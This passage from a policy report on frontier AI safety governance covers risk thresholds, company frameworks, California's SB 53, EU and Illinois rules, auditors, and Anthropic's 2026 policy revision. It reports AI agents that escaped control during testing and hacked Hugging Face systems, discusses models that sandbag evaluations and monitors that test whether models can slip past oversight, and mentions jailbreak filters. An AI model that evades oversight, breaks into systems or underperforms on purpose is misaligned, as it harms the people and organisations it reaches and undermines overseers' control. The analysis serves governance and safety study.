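To bring this down to 0.001, the safeguards must stop 99.5% of the attackers, because 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001. The threshold for the risk indicator is therefore a score of 60%, and the threshold for the control indicator is stopping 99.5% of attackers. If the model reaches 60% and the safeguards stop only 99%, the developer should pause development or deployment until it has better safeguards.

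The pairing forces the developer to reveal how much risk it accepts. A company that promised only "strong safeguards" might settle for stopping 95% of attackers. It would then be accepting a 1% chance of an attack each year, ten times as much, without telling anyone and perhaps without knowing it.

The example also shows that some of the method's inputs are hard to check. Testers could check the safeguards fairly directly, since about 600 independent attempts without a success would support the 99.5% figure with 95% confidence. They can't check in the same way that there are 200 attackers or that each has a 0.1% chance. If there were actually 2,000 attackers, the developer could meet both thresholds and still accept ten times the risk it intended.

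Companies use parts of this pairing without the full calculation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google's early warning threshold for cyberattacks, the company tested more often and introduced safeguards sooner, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). The threshold worked as a trigger, but Google had not tied it to a numerical level of protection. Anthropic now promises filters against weapons misuse that are at least as robust as its first set, which gives outsiders a comparison but no figure for the remaining risk.

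### Does governance transfer more easily than measurement?

SaferAI's researchers suggest that the best scores are in governance because companies can copy it from other industries, while methods for analysing frontier risk are still being developed. METR's counts fit this explanation. All twelve frameworks included some form of accountability and a process for updates, but only nine had capability thresholds and seven covered elicitation.

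In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its scaling policy and reported several lapses. It had completed one round of tests three days late, and responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The company had also promised a safety buffer large enough for a sixfold increase in scale, but found that it couldn't confidently predict such a buffer with its methods. Better scheduling can prevent late tests and a checklist might catch missing elicitation, but neither can solve the buffer problem, because nobody knows how to make that prediction.

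However, the median scores were 20% for governance and 17% for analysis, so most companies had adopted little of either. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Banks have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so frontier developers would not have to invent these roles.

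Some companies' frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decisions about safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found that a committee of OpenAI's board could reverse safety decisions, but that it was unclear who was on the leadership team making them at Meta, and that xAI's framework identified no oversight body. Google's 2026 update has a clear sequence for assessing risk, but a GovAI researcher calls its governance section "thin". That section doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree, although Google may have clearer rules internally.

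Governance is also easier to score well on, because SaferAI assessed whether companies had made commitments. It acknowledged that it did not assess the quality of those commitments or whether companies kept them. A developer can gain governance points by promising to appoint an officer, even if the officer turns out to have little influence, but it would struggle to describe a convincing risk calculation without having done one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no standard outside audit exists to show whether companies keep these promises.

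Low scores for measurement may partly reflect reluctance too. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. A board can set a limit without new science, such as a 0.1% annual chance of causing a mass-casualty attack, though it needs science to find out whether the company meets it. But publishing the limit would be unpleasant, because newspapers would report that the company had accepted some chance of a massacre.

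Governance is therefore probably easier to transfer than measurement, though companies have mostly not transferred it. An independent risk officer or auditor can delay a profitable release, which gives executives a reason to keep such roles weak. Measurement faces similar resistance, as well as scientific gaps. Regulators and boards could quickly improve governance by requiring named people with the power to stop a release, though more rules alone would do less to improve measurement.

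### Does the marking scheme fit?

A sceptic could object that SaferAI judges AI companies by standards better suited to airlines. Its criteria assume that a company can state a tolerance, model the path to harm and choose safeguards in advance, which is easier with a long record of accidents. Anthropic writes in its 2026 policy that it can't yet specify in great detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. A company that admitted this uncertainty would lose marks under SaferAI's criteria, and could score lower than a rival that confidently stated a made-up number.

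SaferAI's researchers partly accept this, writing that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also argue that AI's differences from older industries call for more planning, because a company can't learn gradually from irreversible catastrophes. This is a good reason to decide on safeguards early, but it doesn't show that a company can calculate how good those safeguards need to be.

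The objection is strongest against criteria that need a probability, but it fails against many of the others. A company doesn't need accident statistics to say who can veto a release. SaferAI also accepts qualitative tolerances if they include conditions that someone could check. For instance, a company could commit not to release any model that lets biology undergraduates complete a named laboratory task they would otherwise fail. This involves no probability, but an outsider could tell whether the company had broken the commitment. Companies often use the words "severe" and "acceptable" instead, which an outsider can't check.

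Most companies scored near zero on another criterion, identifying risks that nobody has listed yet. Older industries have no ready method for finding such risks, but companies can still look for them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), Meta holds workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic scenarios and designs new tests if they find any. The workshops may miss an important scenario, but a company that tests only for weapons and cyberattacks is less likely to find it.

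Cohere scored 8% on a scheme designed for catastrophic risk, which gives few marks to a company that concentrates on discrimination and insecure code, however well it handles them. The score is a reasonable measure of how little a regulator could learn from Cohere's framework about weapons or loss of control, but a poor guide to how responsible the company is in general.

SaferAI scored the frameworks before the large revisions of 2026, so some of its criticisms may be out of date. Others still apply. SaferAI objected to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. OpenAI's new framework, for example, still lets the company decide whether to consult outside experts.

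More recent scores from the Future of Life Institute use a different method, in which experts graded companies on their safety practices in general, using evidence up to early June 2026. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority over decisions, the last two of which are matters of governance.

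eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the overall grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Anthropic got 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. In the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, they had 2.67, 2.31 and 2.08. The fuller frameworks therefore came with no improvement in the overall grades. This is only weak evidence about the frameworks themselves, because the index also covers matters such as current harms and information sharing, and a decline there could hide an improvement.

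Standards bodies have also begun to work on the gap. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to help write a US standard for frontier risks, including cyberattacks and biological threats. The project, INCITS 594, is meant to cover the whole process of managing these risks. Its members will have to decide whether to set risk criteria themselves or leave them to each developer, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

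## Do the new laws ask for existing standards, new tests or both?

Companies can ignore a voluntary standard like INCITS 594 unless a law or a customer makes them follow it. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier risk, and the EU had binding duties for models with systemic risk. The state laws mostly require developers to describe what they do, whether or not they use standards. Only the EU's rules go into much detail about how good a dangerous-capability test has to be.

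### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The central duties are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework describing its approach to ten matters. The first is how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. The others include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights and internal governance.

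The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model, at or before release. Like a model card, the report gives the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by putting all this in its system card, a type of document that predates the law. But the law doesn't require a sample question, a human baseline or a description of how the developer elicited the model's capabilities, which a reader would need to check the developer's conclusion.

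SB 53 also covers models that only employees use. The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and how it reviews its tests and safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

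Only the Attorney General can sue for violations, and the maximum penalty for each is $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

### Describing a standard and meeting one

A company can satisfy the clause on standards without meeting any particular standard. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the legislature's analysis of an earlier draft, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". That draft didn't mention standards in its list of what a developer's plan had to cover. In the final law, standards come first on the list, but the developer still chooses which ones to use and how.

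Suppose one developer writes in its framework that ISO/IEC 42001 "informs" its work on biological risk. Proving that the developer broke this promise would be hard, because almost any conduct is compatible with being informed by a standard. A second developer writes that every biological test falls within the scope of its ISO certificate. If it then runs a test outside that scope, it violates SB 53 by failing to comply with its own framework. The second developer has told the public more and taken on more legal risk, so the law gives lawyers a reason to prefer the first developer's wording.

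There is still a good case for the law's approach. No standard specifies how to test whether a model can help someone work with a pathogen, so to require a standard, legislators would have had to invent one or choose one that doesn't cover the problem. A published framework also lets employees and regulators check the developer's conduct against it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

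However, the legislators could have required more evidence without choosing a standard. The July 2025 draft required developers to disclose how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments, how long outside evaluators got with a model, and what limits the company placed on those evaluators. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer had to explain why it was releasing it anyway. The final version of the section contains none of these requirements. The draft would also have required companies to publish their assessments of internal use, which now go to the state as summaries. The dropped requirements would have helped outsiders judge the quality of a test, and companies could have met them with information they already had.

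The final law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could apply to a developer that reports a low risk while hiding a test that suggests otherwise. But the law exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer that honestly trusts a bad test wouldn't violate it.

### What the EU requires of the tests

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still meet these requirements and show in some other way that they comply.

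A company that signs the code must always consider four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each, it must model how the harm could happen, estimate the severity and probability, and run evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art". Under the code, a rigorous evaluation should produce reproducible results that hold outside the test setting. Testers should try as hard to draw out the model's abilities as likely misusers realistically could, and they should account for the possibility that the model is underperforming on purpose. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

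If a developer's model scores 40% on a virology test without web access, SB 53 would let the developer summarise the result and its conclusion in a few lines. The code would also require it to explain why the score is informative about an attacker who can search the web, or to run the test again with a search tool.

The company may then go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, using risk tiers it set in advance and a safety margin. The tiers are based mainly on what a model can do. Its report to the EU's AI Office must justify the judgement in detail and include foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is close to the decision test, because a bad enough result is supposed to stop a release and someone outside the company receives the reasons.

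The company still chooses its own tiers, and a poor test can count as state of the art if nobody has a better one. The public may also see only a summary of the report, so the system depends heavily on whether the AI Office has enough experts to challenge what it receives. The office has some leverage because, since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

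### The AI Act's older model

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses rely much more on familiar processes. To sell its CV-ranking software in the EU, the hiring company will need a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product. It will also need technical documentation, logs and human oversight. Before selling the software, it must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the product meets the law's requirements. The company can do this itself for hiring software, whereas an outside body usually does it for AI in products such as medical devices.

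If a product follows a European standard that the Commission has formally recognised for the EU AI Act, regulators presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't create that presumption. European standards bodies have been writing a separate quality management standard for the Act, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation runs, whereas the Act concerns product safety.

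Those standards were late, which was a major reason the EU postponed the duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The EU therefore began applying its rules on frontier models, where the science is least settled, before its rules on hiring software. It could do so because the code gave companies a way to comply before any formal standard existed.

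For a frontier developer, the postponed rules would be a poor substitute for the code. Like ISO/IEC 42001, they don't specify which capability tests to run, and their conformity assessment starts from an intended purpose.

### New York, Illinois and China

New York and Illinois have largely copied California's law, SB 53. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in late 2025, and the legislature later amended it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the amended version as following the same template as SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

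The Illinois law adds a yearly outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the audit has no equivalent in California or New York and becomes compulsory only in January 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft. A summary of the audit and a redacted report must be public within 30 days. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

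*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, presents the audit as a move from self-reported disclosure to independent verification. The auditor is independent, but compares the developer's conduct with the developer's own framework, so a company with a vague framework would pass more easily than one with a demanding framework.

China relies more on technical standards. Its national standard for the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but regulators draw on it when companies register chatbots for public use. Companies test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. This test is more definite than anything in SB 53, but it mainly covers current risks such as banned political content, discrimination and privacy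 violations. A 90% pass rate would be far too low for questions about weapons, since one useful answer in ten could be enough for an attacker. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is guidance and sets no pass mark for either.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Role of existing standards | Dangerous-capability tests | Outside check |
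|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Developer describes how it incorporates them | Developer sets thresholds and summarises results | Developer discloses how far outsiders were involved |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Yearly compliance audit from January 2028 |
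| EU Code of Practice | In use, with fines possible since August 2026 | Company can follow the code without a formal standard | State-of-the-art tests with serious elicitation | Outside evaluators in most cases |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Central, through European standards | None | Outside body for some products |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | In force | The rule is itself a standard | None, but detailed tests of content | Regulators' review at registration |

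### What an outside auditor could check

The US government has turned to voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own frontier frameworks, did not sign. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December, gives the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". It is also to announce how it will introduce internal controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

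The order of these dates is a little odd, because an auditor could start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors also have no set deadline for finishing. The schedule is very fast too. The accord gives companies about three months from signing, while Illinois allows until 2028. In 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed compulsory audits but would have delayed them until 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the field. The final version of SB 53 has no audit requirement.

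An auditor could check whether a company followed its process or whether its conclusion is correct. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model on laboratory troubleshooting, to strengthen safeguards if a model reaches a score of 60%, and to have a named manager approve the release. The auditor finds a score of 55%, a test date before release and the manager's signature, so the company has kept all three promises.

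Now suppose the testers gave the model no web search, and with it the model would have scored 70%. The company should have added stronger safeguards, but a compliance auditor has no particular reason to notice, since the company never promised web search in its framework. Finding the mistake would be closer to the work of UK AISI than to an ordinary audit, because the auditor would need access to the model without its safeguards, someone who understands virology, and enough time to repeat the test with better tools.

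Some checks fall between these extremes and take days rather than weeks. An auditor can read a sample of transcripts to see whether the model's failures came from missing knowledge, refusals or broken tools. The auditor can also compare the company's score with outsiders' results, and check whether the 60% threshold was written down before the result came in. These checks could show that the company's evidence doesn't support its conclusion, though they can't prove that a model is safe. METR did something similar when it compared Anthropic's public account of research speed with internal data, though no law required that review.

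The accord's focus on internal controls makes an auditor's job easier, because testing a monitor is simpler than establishing the most a model can do. The auditor could plant forbidden actions in a closed test environment and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 30 out of 30, the true miss rate is below about 9.5% with 95% confidence. With 300 planted actions and no misses, the limit falls to about 1%. These figures assume that the planted actions resemble what a model would really do, and a capable model might choose something the auditor hadn't thought of.

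Tests like this matter because a company can have monitoring that works badly. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that evaluation groups including METR have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests, or on prompts to restrain them. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that such a monitor was switched on, but someone would have to try to get past it to find out how much protection it gives.

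Even a simple compliance audit can catch a monitor that nobody turned on. But an auditor who states that a company complied with its framework should also state whether they examined the tests behind the company's conclusions. The Illinois law requires the first statement, and the accord's phrase "monitor model safety" is broad enough to include both.

### Enforcement so far

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the watchdog group The Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law, claiming that OpenAI had violated it when releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", because a company mainly has to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office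 told Fortune that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

The break-in at Hugging Face was an actual loss of control during development, but the state said it didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). It didn't qualify because the law's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and the agents had only entered computer systems. The July 2025 draft also included damage to property, so the legislature had considered wording that might have covered the attack.

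OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, and in August it asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack revealed, but the definition is narrow and might not cover an agent that took over a company's computers to run its own work without exposing confidential information.

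State officials acted without waiting for an amendment. A coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show it could run them safely. California had opened a formal investigation in August, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September.

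California sued on 16 November. The cover of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. Neither the cover nor the state's introduction to the case mentions SB 53. SB 53 could still become part of the case, because the unfair competition law lets the state use violations of other laws.

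Some of the allegations resemble SB 53 violations. The state says OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it monitored its experiments. SB 53 prohibits breaking a published framework or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But an internal policy may not be part of the published framework, and a statement about test environments may not concern a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state also wants a court order, whereas SB 53's penalties are fines.

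An auditor in Illinois will have to determine whether a developer followed its own framework, while a court applying the older laws would have to consider whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI could show that it had followed its framework exactly and still lose a nuisance case if the court found that its testing had unreasonably endangered the public. The court would hear evidence from both sides and could order changes. But such a case comes after the damage, and it may take years for other developers to learn what the court considers reasonable.

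Investigators can also obtain facts that the reporting rules don't cover. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If SB 53 had required reports of such incidents, the state could have received details of each one within 15 days of discovery.

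## Has compliance work displaced safety work or become box-ticking?

The people who write the reports that the new laws require and answer auditors' questions might otherwise be testing models. People who work on frontier risk fear that ordinary compliance, such as bias audits and ISO certificates, takes staff and money from their work. A separate worry is that the frontier safety frameworks have themselves become box-ticking, meeting the letter of a requirement without affecting the risk or any decision about it. People concerned with bias and other present harms complain, conversely, that work on weapons and loss of control crowds out theirs. These claims need different evidence, and one could be true of a company while the others are false.

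| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compliance takes resources from frontier work | Testers' hours before, during and after an audit, and any tests they shortened or dropped | Almost nothing |
| Frontier frameworks have become box-ticking | What staff planned before each test result, and what they did after it | A few decisions and some insiders' accounts |
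| Frontier work crowds out work on present harms | Hours and budgets for each kind of test on successive models | Counts of what developers report |

Published documents are a poor substitute for records of staff time. Anthropic's September 2026 system card gives far more pages to frontier risks than to bias, but page counts don't measure how staff spent their time. Results from one day of automated bias tests can fill several pages, while a laboratory trial that took more than a year would fit in a paragraph.

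### Ordinary compliance and frontier testing

Suppose a developer has ten capability testers who each work 1,600 hours a year, and preparing for an ISO audit takes 3% of their time. The company loses 480 hours of testing, or 12 weeks of one person's work, which might have been enough to investigate one model thoroughly. A separate compliance manager would save those hours, but the salary could have gone to an eleventh tester. A company's compliance spending therefore doesn't show how much safety work it has lost. A company that logs hours by project could find out by comparing the months before an audit with other months, but developers publish hardly any such figures.

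Interviews provide some indirect evidence. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) spoke to ten people from commercial and non-profit developers about tests for bias, privacy, environmental costs and similar matters. One person at a company said such tests often run only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us". Regulation can evidently redirect staff time, so a demanding new rule on bias might take some of it away from frontier testing. The remark also implies that companies do little of this work voluntarily, in which case it can't be displacing much now. Someone at a non-profit complained of having too few researchers to evaluate social impacts at all.

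Some compliance work also reduces frontier risk. An engineer who spends a week preparing evidence for a security audit may discover that too many employees have access to the model weights. That week would count as compliance work, but it would be odd to call it time taken away from safety work.

The claim that compliance work has displaced safety work is therefore plausible, especially for small teams, but nobody has established it. The most detailed public complaint about diverted safety staff comes from inside Anthropic and is about the company's own frontier policy.

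### How formal rules drift away from practice

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often set up offices, plans and procedures because outsiders expect them to. Following the procedures closely could disrupt the real work, so managers keep the procedures separate from it. The hiring company, for example, might create an ethics committee that impresses customers but meets only after engineers have released each update.

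*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) applies this idea to AI, proposing that as regulatory pressure grows, companies add committees, roles and audits without a matching gain in control over what they deploy. This is a proposition for researchers to test, not evidence that frontier developers behave this way.

Lauren Edelman, who studied American employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s, explained how symbolic compliance can satisfy a court. The laws banned discrimination but left it unclear what an employer had to do. Employers created equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures, and judges gradually came to treat these as signs of compliance, often without checking whether they worked. California's SB 53 carries a similar risk because developers write the frameworks they must follow. New York's hiring audits show how much discretion a vague legal definition can leave.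 But Edelman also recognised that such offices can gain real influence, because the people who run them may push for change.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), accounting professor Michael Power described how, as audits spread through British public life, auditors often checked an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself. Organisations also reshaped their work to make it easier to audit. At a frontier developer, a fixed quiz on virology leaves a tidier record than an expert who spends a week exploring what a model can do. A team that expects an audit might choose the quiz, even if the expert would learn more.

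These theories explain how box-ticking can arise, but we can't use them to tell whether a particular company is doing it, because a sincere company and a cynical one may publish the same framework. Accounts by people who ran the process and cases in which following it was expensive are more informative.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy matched capability levels with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic said it would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. A footnote made an exception, which by the policy's second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection.

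On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, two GovAI researchers giving their own views, explain that the company kept its existing safeguards but recast many stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry, including security good enough to stop a state from stealing model weights. The company also no longer promised to make a full argument for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. In return, it added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it aims to meet but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

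Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, published a long account, in a personal capacity, of what had gone right and wrong under the old policy. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, and joined full-time in January 2025. He advised the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, and he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Few people have described in such detail what it is like to run one of these policies. However, he was defending a change he had spent a year pushing for, which gave him a reason to stress the old version's faults.

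### Karnofsky's account of the old policy

Karnofsky thinks a safety policy should reduce risk as much as possible for the business cost it imposes. He expects a rule that requires a huge effort for a modest gain in safety to do harm. The employees who care most about safety often do much of the work the rule creates, which can pull them away from more important tasks. Employees who consider the rule unreasonable may put their effort into meeting its literal requirements, and others may come to resent safety work in general.

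He gives the old policy most credit for stronger defences against jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic wanted robust filters to stop people from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers had to develop the filters, and engineers had to build them into the products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other employees dealt with customers whose legitimate requests had been blocked, and decided who could have an exemption. Partner companies that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Because the policy made the goal official, the Responsible Scaling Officer's team could ask for their help and object when a decision threatened the goal.

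Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether it was worth all the effort. His view is good evidence that the policy was more than paperwork, but it isn't a controlled comparison, since nobody knows what Anthropic would have done without the policy. The coordination also left at least one large gap, with the filters missing from contractors' chats for 11 months.

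The second benefit came from writing things down. When Anthropic activated these protections in May 2025, it prepared a report for its board and the public on why it thought they were good enough. To write it, staff had to gather information from across the company, which taught them where the defences were weakest and which assumptions mattered most. Later, when someone proposed changing a filter or exempting a customer, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Knowing they would have to explain themselves seems to have made employees more careful, whereas Power might have expected a report like this to become a ritual.

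The policy had a mixed effect on security. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave its computers. These make it harder to copy a large file of model weights unnoticed. Karnofsky considers them a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous fixes that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Employees also disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it set a lower standard, which he thinks the company would probably have met without the new limits.

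Karnofsky's strongest criticism concerns the next level of safeguards. People at Anthropic generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached certain capabilities, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without halting development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to a similar extent. Staff could attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope they had more time.

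This also affected how they assessed risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the threshold, its own policy would require a very costly slowdown. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but outsiders can't easily check that. When test results are ambiguous and one reading could cost the company a lot of money, even honest people may find the other reading more convincing.

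His account is therefore evidence that a safety policy can divert safety staff and distort their judgement. But the policy was written for frontier risk, and the work that suffered was also safety work, so his account doesn't support the claim that bias audits or ISO certificates take resources from frontier testing.

### Is a weaker promise a more honest one?

Karnofsky concludes that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, which is the principle behind the Roadmap. Teams that miss a goal can expect public embarrassment, annoyed managers and worse performance reviews, but not a halt to training. He also expects Risk Reports to be more candid, because an unwelcome conclusion no longer commits the company to a pause.

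Karnofsky opposes automatic pauses partly because evidence about risk can remain unclear for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk from its models' help with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked convincing evidence that the risk was high. He thinks that if a company pauses alone during such a period, others will probably see the pause as a false alarm, while its competitors attract investors and staff.

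Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, then became more positive. They agree that competition is a real problem and doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They think it is better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't honor. But they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking an explicit promise to pause would have caused more outcry than publishing a worrying report. They also fear that other developers will weaken their own promises without adding anything comparable to the Roadmap. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

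They suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for the goals in its Roadmap. This would also help settle the dispute about displaced work, because outsiders could see whether safety teams were gaining or losing resources, which they can't learn from a list of goals.

Some harsher critics replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding, and that people had made career decisions on that basis. They argued that if leaders can rewrite a commitment to pause when it becomes inconvenient, it only commits them to pause if they want to. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, and that he had always expected the first version of a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. Critics also objected that he treated the lack of political support for a slowdown as fixed, when Anthropic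 could use its influence to build that support. Some pointed out that he and Anthropic's leaders had a financial interest in the company's success.

Much of the disagreement is about a trade-off. The more a test result can harm a company, the more tempted its staff will be to distort it. If the result has no consequences for the company, they can report it honestly, but it may not change any decision. Karnofsky accepts that the new policy doesn't force Anthropic, or any company that copies it, to write a good Roadmap or Risk Report. He relies on committed employees and on comparisons between companies, so this approach will probably work best at companies that already have such employees, which are also the ones that need it least.

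One early sign suggests that dropping the pause requirement did not remove the pressure to reassure. Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 still left out how uncertain the company was about whether it had crossed the threshold for how much AI speeds up research, even though crossing it would no longer have required a pause.

The trade-off might ease if people outside the company judged whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company could then keep a severe consequence for crossing it without asking its own staff to trigger it. Karnofsky wants regular outside reviews of Risk Reports, but the February policy made them compulsory only at a very high level of capability. He explained that Anthropic had almost no experience with such reviews and would have little recourse if a credible reviewer reached an unreasonable conclusion from secret information. He also admitted that the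 threshold for compulsory review should ideally have been somewhat lower.

### When tests stopped a release

The best evidence that compliance work is not box-ticking would be a test result that made a company do something it didn't want to do. OpenAI had two such cases in 2026, both involving its Astra models.

In August, OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing down a model specifically because of cyber concerns. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model can meet this threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and building working attacks on them without human help.

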